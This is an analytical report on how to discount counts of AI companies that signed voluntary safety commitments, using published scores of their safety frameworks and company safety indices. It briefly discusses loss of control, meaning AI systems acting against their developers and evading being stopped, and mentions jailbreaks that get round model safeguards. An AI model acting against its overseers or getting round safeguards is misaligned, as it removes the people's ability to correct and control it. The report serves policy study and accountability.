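# Adjusting counts of AI safety signatories for the strength and observance of their commitments

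## What companies signed and what a count of signatories measures

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will test, secure and release their most capable models. Governments have usually brokered them, and a company that breaks one faces no penalty under the commitment. Developers have signed several sets since 2023, and the announcements tend to open with the number of signatories. In May 2024, for example, the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 technology companies.

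Two companies that signed the same text may have behaved very differently since. One may have published a detailed policy and kept to it, while the other published nothing. A simple count of signatories gives both the same weight, so it doesn't measure the share of the industry that has bound itself to safe conduct, though it is easily taken for that. An adjusted count gives a signatory less weight the less it promised and the further it has fallen short of that promise. The first step in calculating one is to examine the texts the companies signed.

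### The White House commitments

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated content, report what their systems can and cannot do, research harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

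Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, which brought the total to 16. The signatories did not all make the same commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the July 2023 text applied only to generative models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. On a literal reading, it required nothing of a July 2023 signatory that never surpassed GPT-4. For the September round, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Some signatories do little model development, so the promise to protect model weights barely applies to them.

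Nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues had to rely on the companies' public documents, and could credit them with an average of 53% of what they had promised.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They included all seven companies from the first White House round, and Cohere and IBM from the second. The other seven were xAI, Mistral, Zhipu, Naver, Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more joined in February 2025, a few days before the next summit, in Paris, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) identified the four as Nvidia, the start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

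Much of the White House list reappears in the Seoul text as "current best practices". The new part concerns severe risks. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a signatory undertakes to do the following:

- **Thresholds.** It sets the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close its models are to crossing them.
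- **Holding back.** It describes in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. It goes on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below that threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is enough, it neither develops nor deploys the model.
- **Accountability.** It assigns roles, responsibilities and resources for keeping these promises, and keeps its internal governance under review.
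- **Publication.** It publishes a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit, and reports publicly on how it carries the commitments out. It may withhold details that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has stayed below them. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". Which models a company would refuse to release therefore depends on its framework rather than its signature, and outsiders have nothing to check until the framework is published. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline for publication as 10 February 2025. A company may later change its approach if it publicly explains why.

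### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks rest on if-then rules, which require certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a typical case, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards must already be in place during development.

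The rule works only if the company has tests that bring out everything a model can do, a schedule for running them, and someone with the authority to act on the results. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR looked for nine such elements in the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All 12 had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, and 11 covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had a testing schedule, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven addressed the need to test a model at its full capability.

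Together, these figures imply that six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By contrast, Cohere's framework had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting deployment or development, though the Seoul text is mostly about thresholds and halting. A count of companies that published frameworks treats all 12 equally. METR recorded only whether each element was present, which is a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the same 12 companies against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 34%.

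### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes obligations on providers whether they sign or not. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with those obligations.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to every provider of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk. A company can sign a single chapter. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means.

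This makes the Code's signatories hard to count. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories and put xAI in a separate note. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 at the launch, so the count also depends on the date. The Safety and Security chapter does not apply to a full signatory without a systemic-risk model, so that company's signature covers only documentation and copyright. A count of full signatories includes such companies but leaves out xAI, which signed the one chapter about severe risks.

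A company that publishes a framework now may be responding more to recent rules than to a promise it made in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories of the Code must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, and that a California statute, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework.

### Nominal and adjusted coverage

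*Nominal coverage* is the share of developers that have signed, regardless of what they promised or did. One can also weight developers by their computing power or usage, so that a company serving hundreds of millions of people counts for more than a small start-up.

*Strength* is how much a commitment requires, judged from its text: its scope, whether its thresholds are measurable, how firm its duties are, and what oversight it provides for. *Observance* is how fully the company does what it committed to. A company can easily observe a weak commitment in full. *Adjusted coverage* is nominal coverage discounted for each signatory's strength and observance.

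Suppose an industry has four developers of equal size, called Alpha, Beta, Gamma and Delta. All except Delta sign a pledge to publish a safety framework and follow it, so nominal coverage is 75%. Alpha publishes a demanding framework and follows it fully, so it counts as one company. Beta also follows its framework, but the document contains many phrases like "where appropriate", so an assessor counts Beta as half a company. Gamma never publishes a framework and counts as zero. The total is one and a half companies out of four, an adjusted coverage of about 38%.

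If Delta, which did not sign, has half of all users and the other three companies have a sixth each, weighting by usage lowers nominal coverage to 50% and adjusted coverage to 25%.

Beta's score of one half is a judgement, and another assessor might have given it a third. Gamma's zero is easier to defend. An assessor can attribute it to strength, because there is no text to grade, or to observance, because Gamma broke its promise to publish. Gamma should not lose marks twice, but its score is zero either way.

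### Who published a framework

Stelling and colleagues count 12 signatories of the Seoul commitments that have published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They name six that have not, despite committing to do so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

That accounts for 18 of the 20. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are hard to classify. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance.

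IBM and Samsung are better counted as not having published the document they promised. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so a company that builds none might reasonably feel that it has little to write about. But the promise to publish did not exempt such companies, and a company can evidently write a framework before it has the models the framework is meant for. Magic's policy, for example, commits it to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deploys frontier coding models. With IBM and Samsung counted this way, 12 of 20 signatories, or 60%, have published. Counting both as having published would make it 70%.

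The original signatories did slightly better than the late ones. Ten of the first 16 published a framework, compared with two of the four that joined in February 2025, days before the deadline. These figures include companies that published late. The 12 include xAI, for instance, which released the final version of its framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

The figure of 12 out of 20 is also the best available for December 2026, but the evidence behind it varies in age. METR's tally of all 20 dates from December 2025. Stelling and colleagues still name the same six companies in a text that mentions an event from February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories without a published framework. A recent release by any of the eight would raise the count. Mistral has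 also signed the EU Code in full, so it may have to give the AI Office a framework, but that would not fulfil its promise to publish one.

A company can revise its published policy, so any grade for strength applies to only one version. As of November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4.

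### Nine leading developers

A list of signatories doesn't show what share of companies signed, because it leaves out those that did not. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, tracks nine leading developers whether or not they have signed anything, so the share can be calculated for that group. The table combines its findings on the Seoul commitments and the EU Code with the signatory lists for the White House commitments and a Chinese pledge from December 2024.

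| Developer | White House | Seoul | Framework published | EU Code | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | – |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | Signed | – |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | Signed (as Google) | Yes | Signed | – |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Yes | Declined | – |
| xAI | – | Signed | Yes | Safety and Security chapter only | – |
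| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | Signed | No | No public stance | Signed |
| Mistral | – | Signed | No | Signed | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No public stance | Signed (as Alibaba) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | No | No public stance | Signed |

Seven of the nine companies signed in Seoul, a nominal coverage of 78%. The simplest adjustment is to count only the five of those seven that published a framework, which lowers coverage to 56%. Nominal coverage also depends heavily on which pledge is counted. The White House commitments cover four of the nine, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code covers five.

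Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the Seoul list, but the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) names them among the first 17 signatories of its AI Safety Commitments (DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" in the English translation). Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax are on both lists. Signatories of the Chinese commitments promise to set up safety teams, test models before release with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about capabilities and risks, and do research on frontier safety.

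In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment finds that the Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul commitments closely enough to suggest direct inspiration. The main difference, according to Singer, is that the Seoul commitments focus on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses one, while the Chinese text has more on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. Its nearest equivalent to a threshold is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". It includes no promise to withhold a model and no deadline for publishing a framework.

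Chinese industry bodies added to it in July 2025 with a successor text that covers the prevention of frontier risks and international cooperation. Its sponsors plan to work with signatories on disclosure and testing, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025), a report for the news site IT Home. A year later Alibaba was among the first 31 companies to sign a pact on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). That pact does not address severe risks.

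Counting the Chinese commitments of 2024 as equivalent to the Seoul ones would raise the share of the nine leading developers that have signed a safety pledge from 78% to 100%, even though neither of the two added companies promised to hold back a dangerous model.

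## Scoring the strength of published safety frameworks

The 12 published frameworks range from Anthropic's, which has a named officer responsible for carrying it out, to Cohere's, which has no capability thresholds. Adjusting a count for this difference requires a numerical score for each framework. The most detailed scores come from the SaferAI study, in which Stelling and colleagues rated each framework on 65 criteria. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so readers can trace how a policy's wording led to its percentage.

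### From wording to a score

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers the dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that a model exceeds that level. Risk treatment covers safeguards and the checks on whether they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

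Each criterion gets one of seven scores. A company scores 0% if it never mentions the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% for sparse detail, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive treatment, and 100% for exemplary treatment. The scores are closer together at the ends of the scale because the researchers thought it important to distinguish no mention from a passing one.

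One criterion is risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. For full marks, the company must state a tolerance for each type of risk, at least in words. For example, it might give a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks.

For each type of risk, Meta lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and gets 75%. xAI is more precise about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, giving figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But it sets no tolerance for losing control of a model, so it gets 50%. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe", and gets 10%.

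Meta's 75% is averaged with its scores on two stricter criteria. It scores 10% on giving a probability for each scenario and 0% on giving a fully numerical tolerance, such as a chance below 1% per year of more than $500 million in damage. The average of the three, 28%, makes up four fifths of the score for setting a risk tolerance. The remaining fifth is for consulting the public or regulators, and for justifying any departure from the norms of other industries. Meta gets 0% on both, so its score for setting a risk tolerance is 22%, which is still the highest of the 12.

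Setting a tolerance counts for 35% of its dimension, and the dimension counts for 25% of the total. When the weights are multiplied, the original criterion carries 2.3% of the overall score, so Meta's 75% on it is worth 1.75 percentage points and Google DeepMind's 10% is worth about 0.2 points. The difference of 1.5 points is larger than the gap between the two companies' published totals of 21% and 20%, so a judgement about a single passage can decide which of two similar companies ranks higher.

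The weights are also judgements, and some are debatable. Explaining why the framework leaves out a type of risk counts for 5% of the total score. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for only 3.25%, though the promise to hold back a dangerous model is the core of what the companies signed in Seoul.

### Discretionary language

Wording such as "may" or "as appropriate" leaves a company free not to act. Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will" because they think outsiders should be able to tell from a framework what a company will do. OpenAI and G42 both mention third-party checks of their safeguards against misuse, but neither requires them, and each gets 25%. Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary". Such phrasing is one reason it ranks just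 below Meta in their scoring, while other raters put it well above.

The rule seems to have been hard to apply evenly. Four companies share the top score of 50% for their policies on halting development:

- OpenAI commits to halting development at its "Critical" threshold, but does not address withdrawing a model it has already released.
- Anthropic commits to pausing the training of more capable models, with weaker language about deployment.
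- Meta clearly commits to stopping, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.
- xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

The first three promises have gaps, but a company could still break them, whereas it is hard to see how xAI could break its own. A score of 50% can therefore mean that a promise is firm but covers too little, or that it is optional. An assessor who cares mainly about firmness would have to read the original text.

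Companies also keep discretion in less visible ways. One is to leave the final decision to their leaders. OpenAI's framework makes its leaders responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say. Another is to promise to develop a safeguard later instead of describing it now. Google DeepMind writes of "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations", which gives an outsider little to assess until the risk has arrived.

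The argument for this flexibility is that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a company that commits itself to the wrong measure may distort its risk assessments to fit. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they find it more troubling in one meant to hold the company to account.

A count of signatories uses frameworks in the second way, since it treats a signature as a promise that others can rely on. There is also a practical reason to mark down discretionary language. It would be almost impossible to show that a company had breached a framework that said only what it "may" do, so the company could earn full marks for observance. The discount has to be applied to the strength score because it is unlikely to appear anywhere else.

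### The scores

The table gives each company's four dimension scores and its overall score. The *peer ceiling* is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 companies has on each criterion. The last row shows how many percentage points the median is below this ceiling.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
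|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
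| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |
| Gap | 31 | 22 | 33 | 55 | 36 |

Anthropic and OpenAI score well above the rest, and eight of the 12 companies score 20% or less. No company reaches 50% in any dimension. Microsoft's framework contains all nine elements that METR looked for but scores only 18%.

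An overall score can hide large differences between parts of a framework. xAI scores above the median on identifying risks, partly because it publishes a five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, but its 5% for treating risks is the lowest of any company. It says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards" to protect its models from theft, which earns no credit. Microsoft has the opposite profile, with 7% for identifying risks and 28% for treating them.

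### Why the scores are low

Much of the shortfall comes from the lack of anything measurable. No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it became unacceptable.

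The thresholds for triggering safeguards are often just as vague. Many companies refer to "meaningful uplift", an increase in what a malicious user could do, without defining "meaningful". OpenAI is more exact about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Targets for the safeguards themselves are vaguer still. No framework sets anything like a 1% limit on the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

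The frameworks are also weak on loss of control, the danger that an AI system will act against its developers' intentions and that they will be unable to stop it. A company facing this risk would need positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. The median score for ways of obtaining such evidence is 6%. OpenAI scores highest, at 30%. It lists conditions that would count as reassuring, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously, but does not explain how it would measure them. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gives no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind writes that it is "actively researching approaches". The scores are low partly because researchers have not settled how to control such systems, so a company could hardly write down a proven method.

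That excuse does not apply to oversight, where companies could borrow practices from other industries. One criterion is whether a company has an executive who makes sure that risk management works and has the staff to do it, but who does not personally own the risks. Anthropic comes closest with its Responsible Scaling Officer and scores 75%. It loses marks because the officer's duties include approving training and deployment decisions, so the same person may be both making decisions and checking them. No other company scores above 25%, and eight score zero.

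Seven companies score zero on internal audit. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, because its existing internal audits cover its framework, though it is unclear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only whether staff had followed procedure. External audits are more common. G42 scores 90% for committing to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic scores 75% because its roughly annual external reviews cover only procedure, not outcomes.

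The published frameworks include almost no plans to look for unknown risks before release. Nine of the twelve companies score zero on this measure, and the other three score no more than 10%.

The companies score higher where they can describe something they already have. Ten of the 12 score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Amazon scores 74% for its measures against theft and intrusion, which it describes over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses. No company scores more than 40% for safeguards against misuse, a newer problem for which security teams have fewer established methods.

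### Is the benchmark too demanding?

SaferAI's criteria are modeled partly on nuclear power and aviation, which developed their practices over decades and learned from accidents. Stelling and colleagues largely agree that any young field would score poorly by that standard. They call the benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

The peer ceiling allows a partial test of this reply. The median company falls 82 points short of full marks. It could gain 36 of those points by adopting provisions that other AI companies have already published, so inexperience across the industry cannot be the whole explanation. In governance, the median company could gain 55 of its 80 missing points this way, compared with only 22 of 83 in risk analysis, which fits the view that the methods for risk analysis do not yet exist.

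A weakness of the test is that, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision comes from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company whose models are far from dangerous may find it easy to promise measures it never expects to need. The ceiling therefore shows that some company was willing to publish each provision, but it is weaker evidence that a leading developer could follow all of them at once.

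A different benchmark would also have produced very different numbers. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored company policies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government, and the best company met 82% of them. They examined earlier documents from a different set of companies, so the 82% cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 34%. Neither figure means much without its benchmark, and 34% does not mean that Anthropic has done a third of what safety requires.

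One could instead measure each company against the peer ceiling. Anthropic would then score 63%, the median company 33% and Cohere 15%. The ratios between companies stay the same, so the choice affects the level of an adjusted count far more than the companies' ranking.

### What the scores leave out

The criteria mostly test whether a framework describes a process rather than whether the process is good. A company can score well for clear capability thresholds even if it sets them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. It can also score 90% for promising an audit and then hire a weak auditor. Detecting either problem would require internal documents and test results that outsiders do not have.

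The scores are also based only on the published text, so they will be too low for a company with strict private rules and a thin public document, and too high for one that ignores its published promises. Stelling and colleagues partly defend this choice by arguing that their criteria cover practices a company ought to make public anyway. An adjusted count can handle the scores that are too high, since it discounts separately for observance, but the scores that are too low are harder to correct. For example, Amazon's zero for internal audit means that its framework mentions none, and we can infer little from it about whether Amazon's auditors look at AI.

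One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores for consistency, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This should have removed careless errors, but because the reviewers started from existing scores, we can't estimate how far independent graders would have differed. The choice between 25% and 50% is a matter of degree, and the higher score doubles a company's mark on that criterion.

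SaferAI also contributed to one of the frameworks it graded, G42's, which came third. The study discloses this. The main concern is that people who know what a marking scheme rewards will tend to write a document that scores well on it, though favouritism in the marking is also a concern. G42's lead comes largely from governance, where it scores 38%, while its other three scores are close to the median.

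Removing G42 changes the overall picture little. The median of the remaining 11 companies is still 18%. The peer ceiling drops by about 1.5 points, to 52%, mostly because no other company has anything like G42's management committee for AI risk. An estimate that relies on G42's score would be affected more, and could reasonably be run with and without the company.

### An earlier rubric and the question of adherence

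Two of these omissions, the quality of a process and the likelihood that a company will follow it, were central to an earlier proposal. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out seven criteria, each graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Only four companies had published frameworks at the time, and the paper illustrates the rubric with five invented frameworks.

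The seven criteria answer three questions:

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Can outsiders verify both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Graders judge a framework's credibility by whether a plausible chain of cause and effect links the company's measures to lower risk, and whether evidence and expert opinion support that link. A framework with every recommended component could still get a poor grade if there were no reason to think the components would work.

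Alaga and colleagues call the second group of criteria *adherence*. Feasibility is how hard the commitments are to meet, and whether the company has the skills and resources to meet them. Compliance is how likely staff are to do what the document requires, given who is responsible, what incentives they have and who monitors them. Empowerment means that the people doing the work have enough time, money and information, and that a product team with other priorities cannot overrule them.

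Adherence is a forecast of whether a company will keep a commitment, whereas observance is a record of whether it has. Some commitments have no record yet. For example, a company that has promised to halt development at a certain threshold cannot keep or break that promise until a model reaches the threshold. Until then, an assessor can only estimate how likely the company is to follow through.

Stronger commitments can also be less feasible, and a company may have no realistic means of carrying out a very demanding framework. Such a framework scores well on SaferAI's criteria, but a grader using the rubric would mark it down for feasibility, and perhaps up for credibility.

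However, multiplying SaferAI's score by a full adherence grade would be a mistake. SaferAI's governance dimension already gives marks for clear responsibility, oversight and channels for staff to report breaches, all of which also count as signs of likely compliance in the rubric. A company without them would lose marks twice for the same omission.

Adherence is also the hardest part to judge from outside. Alaga and colleagues suggest surveying independent experts, ideally more than 20, or running a Delphi study, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and then grade again. But the experts would not see a company's budget or staffing with either method. Auditors with access to confidential documents and key staff could see both, if the company cooperates.

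The rubric has no overall grade, because its seven criteria are unlikely to matter equally. A framework that fails on credibility and robustness would not deserve praise for getting an A on everything else. In a footnote, Alaga and colleagues suggest multiplying the three categories instead of adding them:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

An advantage of multiplying the scores is that a company that will almost certainly ignore its framework gets a result near zero, however good the text. In a weighted average like SaferAI's, a high score elsewhere can make up for poor adherence. But the weights in the multiplicative formula combine into a single constant that scales every company's result equally, so no category counts for more than another. To make adherence count for more, one would have to raise it to a power, for instance by squaring it.

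### How the scores have moved

SaferAI has been rating companies since October 2024, when Chow (2024) reported the first results for *Time* in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*. At first, it graded them out of 5. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which explains the system, SaferAI reserved the label "strong" for grades above 4 and judged every company to be far from earning it.

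By July 2025 SaferAI had moved to percentages and the 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. It still rated all 12 companies "weak" or "very weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse than in the first round, but not necessarily because they had changed for the worse. The first ratings gave credit for research papers and for the reports that companies publish with new models, while the later ones considered only the frameworks. A company with a lot of published safety research and few firm commitments would have lost marks without changing anything.

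The July 2025 scores are easier to compare with those in the study. Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21% and xAI from 18% to 16%. OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. xAI had revised its framework in the meantime and lost marks on several criteria because the new wording was vaguer. Whenever one company revised its framework, the researchers rechecked the others' scores for consistency. Anthropic published no new version of its policy in that period, so its lost point presumably comes from this rechecking. Differences of a point between companies, or between years, are therefore best ignored.

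Larger changes may have followed. The highest score in the table, Anthropic's 34%, is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that version with a substantially different version 3.0, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

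## Company-wide safety indices and how far they agree

The Future of Life Institute graded a later revision of that policy, version 3.2, in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, published in July. Besides safety frameworks, the index rates how companies test their models, what harm their products have done and what positions they take on regulation. Much of a company's overall grade therefore has little to do with what it signed, which makes the grade a poor basis for discounting its signature.

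### How the institute grades companies

The institute picked nine companies by their standing on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and by whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. The institute kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection in April 2026.

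Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents, and the rest from a 35-question survey of the companies. They sorted the evidence into six domains and passed it to a panel of seven outside experts, made up of six academics and the head of an advocacy group.

Reviewers gave each company a letter grade for each domain they covered, and not all of them covered every domain. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could treat outside testing as decisive and another could give it little weight. A company's domain score is the average of its reviewers' grades, with an A+ worth 4.3 and an F worth zero. Its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

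| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | C+ | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C+ | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | D- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | C- | F | F | D |
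| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D- | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Letter grades can make a tiny change in score look substantial. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026, although its score fell by only 0.03 points. Future of Life Institute figures put its earlier score at 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. Letter grades can also hide differences. An F covers every score below 0.7, so xAI and Mistral get the same grade although xAI's score is about twice as high.

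These grades were the latest available on 2 December 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition. A new edition may come out soon, since the last winter edition was released on 2 December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

### What the six domains measure

The six domains fit the division between strength and observance only in part.

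| Domain | Indicators | What it mostly measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written commitments | Risk thresholds and oversight in the published framework |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Practice | Dangerous-capability tests, access for outside testers |
| Current harms | 9 | Outcomes | Results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and practice | Strategy for controlling future systems, safety research |
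| Governance and accountability | 4 | Internal rules and practice | Legal structure, treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Public positions and disclosure | Pledges signed, stance on AI legislation |

Only the Safety Frameworks domain measures the strength of commitments. Risk Assessment comes closest to measuring their observance, because the institute tells reviewers to judge the assessments a company has carried out, whatever it has promised. As a result, nobody compares the tests with the company's own framework, so the domain provides useful evidence about conduct but can't show whether a company kept its commitments. A company that promised little but tests a lot would do well, and might get the same grade as one that promised a great deal and delivered half of it.

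Current Harms is the most mixed domain, covering benchmark results alongside watermarking, user privacy and military work. In 2026 the institute added indicators to it for major incidents and military use, which raised the index's total from 35 to 37. Meta fell from a D+ to a D- in this domain, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against it over children's safety. Some of that fall may come from the new indicators.

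### Why the overall grade is a poor discount factor

A company's safety framework determines only a sixth of its overall score. If a company with no framework wrote one that raised its framework grade from zero to an A, its overall score would rise by 0.67 points, slightly less than the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. The rest of the score depends partly on things that nobody pledged in Seoul. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work and OpenAI for its connection to a political fundraising group, Leading the Future. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither is about a broken safety commitment. Some indicators, such as watermarking and bug bounties, do match the White House commitments, but readers can't separate these from the rest using the overall score alone.

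Alibaba Cloud never signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, yet it scores 0.87, above two companies that did, xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33). Ranking Alibaba above Mistral is defensible, because Mistral never published the framework it promised. xAI did publish one, and gets a better grade than Alibaba for both its framework and its risk assessment. It falls behind mainly because of its F on Current Harms, which followed reports that people used its chatbot Grok to produce sexual images of minors. If we leave that domain out and average the grade values for the other five, xAI moves narrowly ahead, 0.54 to 0.48. The harm was serious and belongs in a rating of how responsible xAI is, but it is weak evidence of how much xAI promised on severe risks from frontier models.

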